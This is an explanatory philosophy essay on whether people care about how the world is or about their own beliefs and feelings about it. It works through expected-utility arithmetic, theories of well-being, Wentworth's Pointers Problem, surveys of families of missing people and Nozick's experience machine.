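# Whether people value how the world is or what they believe about it, including when they never find out

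## Three things a value can be about

A value, in the broad sense, is something a person cares about, and it can concern the outside world or the person's own mind. Suppose Ruth hopes that her friend Paul, who moved abroad, is well. She could care about Paul's own condition, such as whether he is healthy, has company and likes his work. She could instead care about believing that he is well, or about the relief that this belief brings.

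Ruth may want Paul to be well, to believe that he is well, or to feel cheered. Usually all three happen together. Paul is well and writes to say so, and Ruth believes the letter and is cheered by it. But if the letter is lost or Paul lies in it, whether Ruth has got what she wanted depends on which of the three she wanted.

A person with a world-directed value cares that something is the case, whether or not they ever believe or learn it. A person with a belief-directed value cares about their own belief or estimate that it is the case. A value can also be about a feeling, which is distinct from the belief. A sedative could make Ruth calm without any belief about Paul, and if she were depressed, she could believe that he is well and feel nothing. But the feeling normally follows the belief and has no direct link to Paul's health, so wanting the feeling is mostly like wanting the belief.

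One wish can have more than one of these objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, which is an intrinsic desire. He also wants it because he would sleep badly otherwise, which makes it an instrumental desire as well. Psychological hedonists would deny that he has the intrinsic desire, because they hold that people ultimately want only their own pleasure. On their view, Ruth wants Paul to be healthy only as a means to her own relief. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, finds that generalization too simple.

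### Desire and satisfaction

A desire is a state of mind that tends to make a person act, feel and think in favour of something. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This theory fits Ruth poorly if she can do nothing for Paul, and some of its defenders would call her attitude a wish rather than a desire. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so.

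On that rival theory, Ruth's pleasure responds to how things seem, and it marks her as someone who wants Paul to be well. She can still want him to actually be well, so the word "seeming" in the theory does not imply that all desires are about appearances.

Most theorists treat the object of a desire as a state of affairs, even when people mention only a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might own a cup of tea soon without drinking it, drink one some day, or drink one soon, and there is a fact about which of these would give her what she wants. We can test Ruth's hope in the same way, by asking whether it comes true if Paul is well and she never hears of it, or if he is ill and his sister writes that he is thriving. The test has limits, since Nora may protest that she did not get what she wanted if the tea is stale or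 poisoned, and Ruth may not have decided whether a healthy but lonely Paul counts as "well".

In the technical sense, a desire is satisfied when what the person desires is the case. The person need not know that it is the case or feel fulfilled. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives this as the standard account. The definition leaves open what the desire is for. If Ruth wants only to believe that Paul is well, then believing it satisfies her desire, whether or not he is well.

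### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, put the same distinctions in numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility u(X) is a score for an outcome X. The expected utility E[u(X)] is the average of the scores of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it:

E[u(X)] = p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + …

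The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. Whether she should take the umbrella therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

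Suppose that Paul's being well scores 10 for Ruth, his not being well scores 0, and her credence that he is well is 0.7. Her expected utility is then 7, although neither outcome scores 7. If her value is world-directed, the actual score is 10 or 0, depending on whether Paul is well, and 7 is her estimate of it. If a cheerful letter from his sister then raises Ruth's credence to 0.9, her estimate rises to 9, but the actual score does not change.

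Suppose instead that Ruth's value is belief-directed, so she scores her own confidence, at ten points times her credence. Then 7 is her actual score rather than an estimate of it, and the letter raises that score to 9 even if the sister made everything up. The arithmetic alone therefore does not show whether a number is an estimate of how well things are going or her actual score.

The word "utility" has added to the confusion because its meaning has shifted. The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used it to mean pleasure or happiness, so utility in their sense measures only feelings. Contemporary decision theorists usually use it to describe preference, so an outcome has more utility for an agent if the agent prefers it. People can prefer one distant or unobserved outcome to another, so utility in the modern sense is not limited to states of mind. Nor is it limited to self-interest;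 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who prefers to die so that a child may live.

### Four combinations of fact and belief

Paul is well or he is not, and Ruth believes that he is well or she does not. That makes four combinations.

| | Ruth believes that Paul is well | Ruth does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Paul is well** | Success on both readings | Success only if her value is world-directed |
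| **Paul is not well** | Success only if her value is belief-directed | Failure on both readings |

Ruth may value Paul being well, or she may value believing that he is. When her belief is accurate, both values lead to the same preference, so daily life seldom forces anyone to choose between them. They differ when Paul is well but Ruth doesn't believe it, and when he is unwell but she believes he is fine. Asking her which of these two situations she would prefer is a direct way to find out what she values. If she wants the feeling that comes with believing he is well, her answer will usually be the same as if she valued the belief itself. The exceptions arise because a sedative can produce the feeling without the belief, and depression can prevent the feeling even when she has the belief.

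Some philosophers accept a stricter standard, the awareness requirement, on which a satisfied desire benefits a person only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. Only the top left cell can meet this standard, and even that cell may include too much. Ruth could believe that Paul is well because of a forged letter and happen to be right, and awareness presumably requires more than a belief that is true by luck. The requirement is about benefit, though, so someone can hold it and still grant that what Ruth wanted was for Paul to be well.

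The grid simplifies in two ways. Its right-hand column groups a Ruth who is convinced that Paul is ill with a Ruth who has no idea, though their situations are very different. We can distinguish them by using Ruth's credences. The rows also assume that Paul is either definitely well or definitely not. For most wishes it is harmless to assume a definite answer, but for some the dispute is about whether there is one.

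### Three separate questions

What someone wants, what is good for that person, and whether anyone could ever tell are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse.

One question is what a person values. This concerns her psychology, and the evidence is what she does, what she says, and whether she would choose for something to be true or to believe that it is, if she could not have both.

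A value can also be about what benefits the person. Philosophers use "well-being" for how good a life is for the one who lives it, as distinct from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a good quality but is not good *for* the painting. Likewise, a gift to charity may be morally good and help the people who receive it, but it may or may not benefit the giver. In 1903, G. E. Moore doubted that "good for me" has any meaning of its own. He argued that someone who calls pleasure good for him can mean only that the pleasure is good or that his having it is good. The usual answer is that this leaves out what makes well-being a distinct kind of value, which is that it is good for someone in particular.

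The remaining question is whether any fact determines if the value was satisfied. The answer does not depend on whether anyone can discover that fact.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Heathwood reproduces, shows how the answers can differ. Parfit meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery made his own life go any better. Some philosophers disagree, though they accept that he wanted the recovery and that it happened, so those two facts are not enough to settle whether it benefited him.

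People may also knowingly want what is worse for them. Someone may tell the truth because she cares about honesty, even though it will do her great harm. Mark Overvold used such cases to object to desire-based accounts of well-being. Self-sacrifice means acting voluntarily, with full information, and against one's own best interest. But a person who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do, so if getting what she most wants is always best for her, self-sacrifice is impossible. Heathwood replies that a theory can add up all the desires that a life satisfies and frustrates. Choosing the outcome she prefers most can then be a real sacrifice, because it may leave more of her other desires unmet than some alternative would.

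The economist Amartya Sen allowed for the same gap by giving each person several rankings of outcomes instead of one. One ranking covers narrow self-interest. A broader one includes sympathy, such as the pain of watching another person suffer. A third represents the person's commitments, which may require her to act against her interests even in the broader sense. Ruth's distress at the thought of a sick Paul is sympathy. Her readiness to help him even when it leaves her worse off and she never learns whether the help worked looks more like commitment.

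On some theories, something can also be good for a person who does not value it. Heathwood describes a man, Henry, who reads that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life and so learns a great deal about insects. He finds that he does not care about any of it and never will. Anyone who thinks knowledge is good for people regardless of their attitudes has to conclude that this knowledge is good for Henry, even though he does not value it.

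There may or may not be a fact that settles whether a desire is satisfied. T. M. Scanlon mentions a desire about whether blue was Napoleon's favourite colour. A collector might badly want it to have been blue. If Napoleon preferred blue but left no record of it, the collector's desire is satisfied and nobody will ever know. If he leaned towards blue in some moods and green in others, there may be no fact of the matter. The collector wants the same thing in both cases. Scanlon himself was writing about benefit, and he thought it odd to suggest that the answer could affect the collector's well-being at all.

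### Three families of theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. These are theories of what benefits a person, not of what people value, although desire theories define benefit in terms of what people want.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are, and Mill added that some kinds are better in quality than others. For a hedonist, Paul's good health benefits Ruth only through what she feels, and a false belief would do her as much good if it pleased her equally. The best-known objection relies on Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which would supply any experience a person asked for.

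Desire theorists hold that a person's good consists in getting what she wants. On the simplest version, every satisfied desire counts, so Ruth benefits if Paul is well, even if she never learns of it. The theory spread in the twentieth century alongside welfare economics, partly because economists can observe choices more easily than they can measure pleasure. Few defenders keep the simplest version. Many count only intrinsic desires, or only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, and some add the awareness requirement. The theory still concerns the actual things people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who wants to write a great novel, not merely to have the experience of writing one.

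Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are common entries, and pleasure may also be on the list. Some of these theorists, called perfectionists, say that each entry is good because it develops human nature, while others offer no single explanation. Critics find the approach elitist, and one response is a hybrid theory on which the listed goods benefit only people who also want or enjoy them. The entries differ in how much they depend on fact and belief. Friendship requires a real friend, while knowledge requires both a truth and a belief in it. If knowledge is on the list, Ruth gains something by learning how Paul is, even if she learns that he is ill.

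## A missing person whose fate is never learned

Suppose Paul stops writing to Ruth, his phone number goes dead, and nobody she can reach knows where he went. Ten years later she still hopes he is living happily somewhere, although she does not expect to find out. In *The Pointers Problem*, which is about how an artificial agent could learn what people want, John Wentworth (2020) observes that he may prefer that someone who vanished ten years ago live out a happy life, and yet never learn whether they did. He treats the case as ordinary. People care about plenty of things they do not know and never will, such as whether a stranger they will never meet is happy at this moment.

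While Paul was only abroad, a visit or a phone call could correct Ruth's mistakes about him, but now nothing will. If her hope can still come true or fail, she is hoping for something other than a belief or experience of her own, because those will be the same either way.

### Acting on estimates while caring about facts

A latent variable is a quantity in someone's world-model (their internal picture of what exists and how it behaves) that they infer and never observe directly. Paul's happiness was a latent variable for Ruth even when he sat across the table from her, because she inferred it from his smile, which could have been forced. On Wentworth's account, trees and cars are latent variables too, since the eye receives only light and the brain infers the objects. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Paul's disappearance took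 away most of Ruth's evidence about his happiness, but she had never observed that happiness directly.

Wentworth models a person as a textbook decision-maker. The agent has a causal diagram of variables, X, holds credences about them, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. Most of these variables are latent, so the agent may never learn the actual utility, u(X), and has to rely on its estimate.

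The agent uses the estimate only to choose, though this can make it look as if the agent cares about the estimate itself. A captain in fog steers by a gauge that shows the depth of water under the keel. All her decisions depend on the reading, but she would gain nothing by tampering with the gauge to make it show deeper water, because she wants to keep the ship off the rocks. If Ruth's value is world-directed, the same is true of her beliefs about Paul.

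Wentworth took up the subject because mistaking the estimate for the value has practical consequences. He imagines a person ranking possible worlds from pictures that an AI system shows them. In one world a genocide is taking place in a country that the pictures barely show, so the person ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. The ranking accurately records the person's estimates but is a poor guide to what they want. If some pictures show mass graves and the person ranks those worlds low, the system may infer that people want massacres kept out of the news.

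Wentworth hesitates to speak of the "true" utility at all, because a latent variable, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not correspond to anything in the world. This is less of a problem in Paul's case, since he certainly existed and something happened to him.

One reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* thought that it neglected learning. People change their minds about what the world is like, so a value has to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to hold. The reviewer proposed attaching the value to a simple, fixed description and giving each detailed hypothesis a rule for translating its states into that description. Ruth may suspect at first that Paul is in prison and later that he has started a new life under a different name. Each hypothesis translates into "Paul is well" or "Paul is not well", and her utilities attach to those descriptions. She can then revise her whole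 account of what happened to him without changing what she values.

### Aid, a forged letter and a search

A numerical example shows where caring about Paul and caring about one's belief in his welfare lead to different choices. Suppose Ruth's credence that Paul is well is 0.5, and u is 100 if he is well and 0 if he is not, so her expected utility is 50. She can do one of three things, all at the same cost.

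She can send aid to the region where Paul disappeared, through a charity that will never report back. This raises the chance that he is well from 0.5 to 0.55. She can instead forge a cheerful letter from him and post it so that it arrives years later, when she expects to have forgotten the forgery. The letter leaves his chance of being well at 0.5 but will raise her later credence that he is well to 0.95. Her third option is to pay for a search that is certain to reveal whether he is well but cannot change the answer. Her later credence will then be either 1 or 0, with equal probability.

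| Option | Expected utility now, E[u] | Expected later belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Send aid, unseen | 0.55 × 100 = 55 | 0.55 × 100 = 55 |
| Forge a letter and forget | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| Search honestly | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 |

Ruth should send the aid if she cares about whether Paul is well, but forge the letter if she cares about what she will later believe, because the letter scores 40 points higher than the aid by that standard.

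The aid scores 55 in the right-hand column only because Ruth remembers sending it. If a stranger sent the same aid without telling her, Paul's prospects would improve just as much, but her belief would stay at 50. She would want the stranger to do this if her value were world-directed, but would have no reason to care if it were purely belief-directed.

The search does no better than doing nothing because, in this example, nothing follows from the result. That may seem odd, given how hard people look for those they have lost, but much of the value of finding out about someone lies in being able to help them. If Ruth could put things right one time in five when the search found Paul in trouble, the search would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 60, which is more than the aid.

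*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) draws the same distinction between two ways of programming an agent. Both agents have a function that calculates utility from what they currently know. The first agent chooses the action after which it expects that function to return the highest number. The second uses its present knowledge to calculate how good the results of each action would be, and chooses the best action. The first would accept a chance to become falsely convinced that all is well, and the second would decline it, even though they share a utility function and all their beliefs. Ruth would be following the first agent's procedure if she forged the letter.

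If she refused to forge it, that would be weaker evidence than it seems. She might refuse because she dislikes deceiving herself or thinks forgery is wrong, regardless of how much she cares about Paul.

### Why honest evidence cannot separate the two values

In the table, the columns agree for the aid and for the search. This follows from a rule of probability, often called the law of iterated expectations:

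E[E[u | evidence]] = E[u]

The inner expression, E[u | evidence], is the expected utility Ruth will calculate after seeing a piece of evidence. The outer E averages this over all the evidence she might see, weighted by how likely she now thinks each piece is. This average equals her present expected utility.

The proof takes a few lines when there are only two outcomes. For any piece of evidence e, the probability of seeing e, multiplied by the probability that Paul is well given e, is the probability that both hold:

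P(e) × P(well | e) = P(well and e)

Adding this up over every possible e gives P(well), the probability that Paul is well, because exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will turn up. Multiplying by 100 turns the probabilities into Ruth's utilities.

Suppose a traveller passes through the town where Paul may be living. If Paul is well, there is a 0.6 chance that the traveller will report seeing him in good health. If he is not, there is a 0.1 chance of the same report by mistake. Ruth's credence that Paul is well is 0.5, so she should expect a report with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If it comes, her credence rises to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. If it does not, her credence falls to 0.20 / 0.65, or about 0.31. The average, 0.35 × 0.86 + 0.65 × 0.31, is her original 0.5. A report would raise her credence more than silence would lower it, but silence is more likely.

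So Ruth cannot plan to become more confident by making honest enquiries. The rule also holds after she does something that changes Paul's prospects, provided she takes that into account. If she values belief in proportion to credence, each option that leaves her updating honestly on everything she knows gets the same score whether she cares about Paul or about her belief.

The rule does not apply to the forged letter because Ruth's present knowledge does not support her later credence of 0.95. She knows now that the letter will arrive whether or not Paul is well, so the probability that he is well, given that it arrives, is still 0.5. She will later forget this and treat the letter as genuine, so she expects to overestimate the probability by 45 percentage points. If she remembered, she would recognize her own forgery, and her credence would stay at 0.5.

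The case is slightly different when someone else lies to Ruth. If she already suspects that Paul's sister would invent good news to spare her, she can treat a letter from the sister as weaker evidence. She still cannot expect her confidence to rise on average. But the sister can predict that Ruth's confidence will rise, because she knows she will send a cheerful letter whatever has happened.

The argument assumes that Ruth reasons well and values belief in proportion to credence, and either assumption can fail. Wishful thinking could raise her confidence without any forger. She might also find uncertainty hard to bear. Suppose her peace of mind is worth 100 points if she is sure that Paul is well, 40 if she is sure that he is not, and only 10 while her credence is 0.5. An honest search then gives her an expected 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 points, against 10 for not searching, although it does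 nothing for Paul and leaves her average credence unchanged. With other numbers she would have a reason to avoid finding out, as some people do with medical tests. So eagerness to know does not by itself show that a person's value is world-directed.

### Valuing people one never thinks about

In a later review of his own post, Wentworth addressed the objection that caring about the actual world is too demanding, since nobody can estimate how each of its billions of people is doing, let alone add the estimates up. He compared the way people treat the world to lazy evaluation, a programming technique. A programmer can represent an infinite list in little memory by storing a rule that generates its items and computing each item only when the program needs it. Similarly, on Wentworth's account, Ruth could use her general knowledge of cities and families to work out a good deal about life in a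 distant town, but she does so only if a question about it comes up.

Values can be lazy in the same way. Suppose that total utility is a sum with one term for each person:

u = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

If a decision affects only X₃, the agent needs to compare only the values of f(X₃) under each option, because all the other terms stay the same. If one option would raise f(X₃) from 40 to 45 and the other would leave it at 40, the first is better by 5, whatever the total is. Wentworth gives the example of a random person in Mumbai, whose happiness he values but never needs to think about, because any effect his actions have on it is lost in noise. Likewise, Ruth may go for months without thinking about Paul and still care how he is.

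The shortcut works because the terms are separate. They would not be separate for someone who cares about equality, who cannot tell how much good it does to help one person without knowing something about how the others are doing.

Lazy evaluation also makes such values hard to detect. Wentworth points out that how much a person values people they cannot affect cannot be inferred from their choices. A sceptic could say that crediting an agent with valuing the person in Mumbai explains nothing, because it behaves exactly like an agent that does not. One reply is that the two would behave differently if they had the chance to help. If Ruth could help the person in Mumbai without giving anything up, and she did, that would be evidence that she had cared all along. But the chance may never come, and people are not always good at predicting what they would do if it did.

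In his review, Wentworth also explains how he came to the subject. While reading about how companies reward their employees, he noticed that sometimes nobody can tell, even afterwards, who made a mistake. Similarly, nobody can settle a bet if the outcome stays unknown. He then realized that people sometimes can't tell afterwards how good an outcome was. His example is paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. We would care whether our names were on it, but if someone removed the plaque at the last minute, we might never find out. The mathematics of utility doesn't require people to learn their utility later, though they tend to think of it as something they will learn.

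The plaque involves nobody else's welfare, so our feelings about it cannot be sympathy, as our feelings about Paul could be. Wentworth supports the example by observing that we would be quite unhappy to learn that the engraver had left our names off, but this does not settle the matter, because a customer who wanted only to believe that her name was in space would also be unhappy to learn the truth. Asking whether she would pay for an inspector who silently corrects mistakes before the launch would not help either. Knowing about the inspector would raise her confidence by as much as it raised the chance that her name was there, so she would pay, and so would a customer who wanted her name to actually be in space. As with the forged letter, the two customers' preferences would differ only when a choice involves deception, for example between a careful engraver and a careless one whose false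 certificate they would never doubt.

### What the relatives of missing people want

Many people live with something like Ruth's situation, and researchers have asked some of them about it. The usual term for the experience is ambiguous loss, which the psychologist Pauline Boss coined. *Total pain in the indirect victims of the desaparecidos* quotes her definition of it as "an unclear loss", in which someone is missing either physically or psychologically. A missing relative is physically absent but still present in the family's thoughts, whereas a relative with dementia is physically present but psychologically absent. Boss distinguishes ambiguous loss from post-traumatic stress, which follows an event that is over, because the trauma of a disappearance continues and may never end for the relatives.

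Relatives might want good news, the truth, or the missing person's welfare. They ask for proof of a death, which would be of little use to them if they wanted only to believe that the person was well. *Voices of the Missing* (2026) reports on interviews, discussion groups and workshops that the International Committee of the Red Cross held between December 2025 and June 2026 with the families of people who had disappeared in Syria. It found that 85.5 per cent of the families believed their relative was dead, and nearly all of them insisted that they needed proof before they could accept it. Although the missing person had been the main earner in about six in ten families, more families named the search as their first priority (53 per cent) than economic help (45 per cent).

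An earlier survey in Sri Lanka found a similar demand for information among families who were much less sure what had happened. The ICRC's *Living with Uncertainty* (2016) reports interviews with 395 families, of whom 36 per cent believed their relative was dead, 31 per cent believed the relative was alive, and 33 per cent were unsure. Of those who were unsure or believed the relative was dead, 68 per cent expected the authorities to give them details. Of all the families, 79 per cent wanted information about remains or the remains themselves. Two thirds of the families had refused to accept a death certificate without proof, even though they needed one for tasks such as closing a bank account.

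These findings count against the idea that relatives want only comfort, but other evidence fits it better. Katz (2021), in *Everything Seems So Illogical*, interviewed 22 relatives of missing people in Israel and drew on what others had told journalists. One woman was willing to rely on anything that might indicate her brother was alive. Dennis, whose grandfather had been missing for five years, saw an advantage in having no news, because he could think of his grandfather as alive somewhere not far away. He added that "maybe he even feels good", and thought that this possibility might be keeping his grandmother alive. Dennis seems to value the belief for what it does for those who hold it. Even so, the comforting thought is about how his grandfather feels, and would hardly comfort someone who did not care about him.

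Payments to fraudsters are also hard to interpret. A Syrian mother told the ICRC, "I know they are scamming me, but I have hope." Another paid 7,000 US dollars for information about her son and found she had been cheated. A mother who pays may be buying hope. She may also think a lead with a one-in-fifty chance of being genuine is worth following when her son could be in a cell. In that case she is acting for his sake, though her estimate of the odds is poor.

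Families may also have several motives for wanting the truth. If a missing man is in detention, his family needs to know where he is before they can help him. If he is dead, they may want to bury him properly. In Sri Lanka, the ICRC noted, mourners perform funeral rites so that the dead can depart in peace, so families who ask for remains are asking partly for the dead person's sake. Families may also want the uncertainty to end because it is making them ill, or because a wife cannot deal with property in her husband's name. *Locked in grief* (Isuru, Bandumithra and Williams, 2021) describes ambiguous loss as a barrier to adjusting to grief, which leads to depression and conflict with others. A relative can have all these motives at once, and a survey that asks people to rank their needs will not distinguish one motive from another.

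Relatives of missing people in several countries have said that a confirmed death would be easier to bear than not knowing. Some Syrian families told the ICRC this, but even those who suspected their relative was dead often resisted a formal declaration of death because they feared abandoning hope. Amir, whose mother had been missing for 20 years, told Katz that everybody hopes to find their relative alive, then lowered his voice and said he wanted the story to be over. Other relatives envied people who could visit a parent's grave.

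This does not show that they care more about their own peace of mind than about whether the person is alive. Amir may mean that, whatever has happened to his mother, he would rather know. Or he may mean that he would rather she were dead and he knew it than go on not knowing, even if she were alive and happy. Only the second meaning puts his own relief above her welfare, and his words could mean either. *Waiting between war and loss* (Keleş, Baloglu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 Syrian refugees in Turkey, including a woman whose father had been missing for nine years. When people began to find bodies, she thought that finding a body was easier than having him still missing. Her father was later found alive, and nothing in her remark suggests that she would have preferred to find his body.

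There is more direct evidence of concern for the missing person. Sri Lankan families worried about how their relatives were faring. One wife in the study by Keleş and colleagues said that she would stay where she was until her husband came and she saw that he was safe. But she hopes both that he is safe and that she will see it, and for most relatives these come together with having the person back. An Australian police practice partly separates them. When officers find a missing person, they confirm the person's identity and check their health. According to the official guidance in *Located missing persons*, they then tell the next of kin that they have found the person, but do not have to say where. A family can therefore learn that someone is alive without getting them back. Their reactions would help to show whether they had wanted the person's safety or a reunion, though not what they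 would have wanted if no news had ever come.

To find that out, a researcher would have to ask relatives whether they would rather the missing person were alive and happy without their ever knowing it, or dead while they always falsely believed that all was well. The studies do not report answers to that question. Keleş and colleagues' sample questions are about the missing person, the disappearance and changes in the family. It would be cruel to ask relatives to make this choice. The samples also favour people who are still looking for answers. The ICRC drew its Syrian families from those who had recently been in touch with it, so families who preferred not to know may be under-represented.

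Boss (2017), in *Families of the missing*, writes that therapy aims to help these families live well without an answer. She attributes their suffering to the ambiguity itself, which lies outside the family. Therapists who work with them do not try to persuade them of a particular answer. A therapist who could convince a mother that her son was safe might relieve her distress more quickly, but she would still not know what had happened to him.

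## The experience machine

Researchers can use an imaginary machine to ask people whether they would give up the truth for a comforting illusion, a question they can hardly put to the family of a missing person. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) supposed that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain to give them any experience they desired. The person would think and feel that they were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick asked whether we should plug in for life.

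In Nozick's thought experiment, people who worried about missing something could choose from a library of experiences drawn from the lives of others. They would choose two years' worth at a time, coming out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Inside, they would not know they were there. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay out to look after others. Nozick asked readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines.

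Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had long been in the tank was brave, kind or witty. Many also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. He then imagined other machines that would satisfy some of these wants, including a "result machine" that would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. He was most disturbed that all the machines would live our lives for us.

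In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revised the thought experiment to remove some distractions. People now enter the machine for the rest of their lives, without the earlier version's breaks every two years. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, users forget that they entered, and a random device can add uncertainty. The sample experiences are grander, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone and being loved in return. Nozick asked whether a life in the machine would be at least as good as any other, as it would be if nothing mattered except a person's own experiences. He was not asking whether to try the machine for a while, or whether it would be better than a life of torture.

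### One machine, two arguments

Philosophers mostly use the machine against hedonism about well-being. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument in three lines:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The machine can also provide evidence about what people value, but that argument needs different premises:

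1. If people cared only about how their lives feel, they would plug in whenever the machine offered better feelings.
2. Most people would refuse, even if they accepted all the terms of the story.
3. The best explanation is that they also care about what is actually the case.
4. Therefore, most people hold some world-directed values.

That most people value reality doesn't imply that everyone should, and that everyone should doesn't imply that most people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns against the first inference, since most people also value wealth, and those who don't are not necessarily making a mistake. A defender of the inference can say that reality matters to so many people because it really is good for them, but that is a further claim about what best explains why they value it.

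Some critics thought that Nozick made this jump himself. They took him to argue that plugging in would be bad for us because we would not want to do it, and objected that this assumes a desire theory of well-being from the start. Bramble replies that Nozick rejected that argument in 1989, when he wrote that the connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". On Bramble's reading, Nozick offers no argument for the first premise against hedonism. He asks what we would choose only to help us see that plugging in would not be best for us, and he assumes most readers will find this obvious. Bramble adds that the machine is also a problem for desire theories, because a few people say they would gladly plug in, and most of us still think they would be missing something.

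The philosopher Fred Feldman suspects that Nozick was instead making a psychological claim in the 1974 passage. He observes that Nozick never mentions welfare there, and writes almost entirely about what matters to us, what we desire and what we would choose. Bramble answers that Feldman relies on the earlier book alone. But Nozick also makes the psychological claim in the later book, where he writes that a person who unknowingly takes pleasure in things that are not so "wants them to be so".

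What people think is best for them can differ from what they want. Bramble finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person, but he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. A mother might refuse to plug in out of duty to her children while believing that the machine would be better for her.

### Offering people a way out

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they would have to give up the life they know. In a 2010 study, he reversed the case by asking participants to imagine that they were already connected. Ross (2022) quotes his scenario at length in *A Response to The Experience Machine*. A man comes to the door and explains that neurophysiologists have plugged the participant's brain by mistake into an experience machine meant for someone else, and that a computer program has produced all of the participant's experiences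 so far. The participant can either stay connected and forget the conversation or go back to real life.

According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard put this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. When the visitor said nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to return to them. That fell to 13 per cent when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, and was only 50 per cent when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. In a later version, the visitor warned that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced, and Ross reports that 59 per cent chose to stay. The 13 per cent figure comes from the prison version, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the result for the reversed machine in general.

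According to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, there were only 24 students for each version, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. With 13 of 24 choosing to leave, the share among similar students in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent.

### The argument from status quo bias

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives everyday examples. When experimenters rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar, only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap. In a field study of electricity customers, one group had an expensive, reliable supply and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the option the researchers had marked as their current one, and only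 6 per cent wanted what the other group had. This is partly because people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss.

One way to detect the bias is to swap which option is the status quo, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call the reversal test. De Brigard's cases do this, but he did not test the original case on his students. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. The table compares the results with what two single-minded people would do.

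| Version | Someone who cares only about reality | Someone who cares only about keeping their present life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | Refuses | Refuses | 84% |
| Reversed, nothing said about life outside | Leaves | Stays | 54% |
| Reversed, life outside very different | Leaves | Stays | 41% |
| Reversed, artist in Monaco | Leaves | Stays | 50% |
| Reversed, prisoner | Leaves | Stays | 13% |

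In the original case, someone who values reality and someone who prefers the life they already have would both refuse to plug in, so a refusal doesn't show which preference they acted on. In the reversed cases, people imagine they are already in a machine and choose whether to leave. If they cared only about reality, they would all leave, even for a life in prison, but far fewer did. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have been living, whether or not it is virtual, and that refusals in the original case are therefore no evidence that they value contact with reality.

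However, if the students cared only about keeping their present life, none would leave the machine, and about half did when they knew nothing about the life outside. Suppose that everyone either always chooses reality, always keeps what they have, or always chooses the machine. If 84 per cent refuse the original machine, the other 16 per cent always choose the machine. If 54 per cent leave the reversed one, they always choose reality, and the remaining 30 per cent keep what they have. With the warning, the figures become 41 per cent for reality and 43 per cent for keeping what they have. This estimate is crude, since it combines students from different universities, and the prison result shows that most people's choices depend on what they would be leaving for. But it suggests that bias could explain a large part of the refusals, though not all of them.

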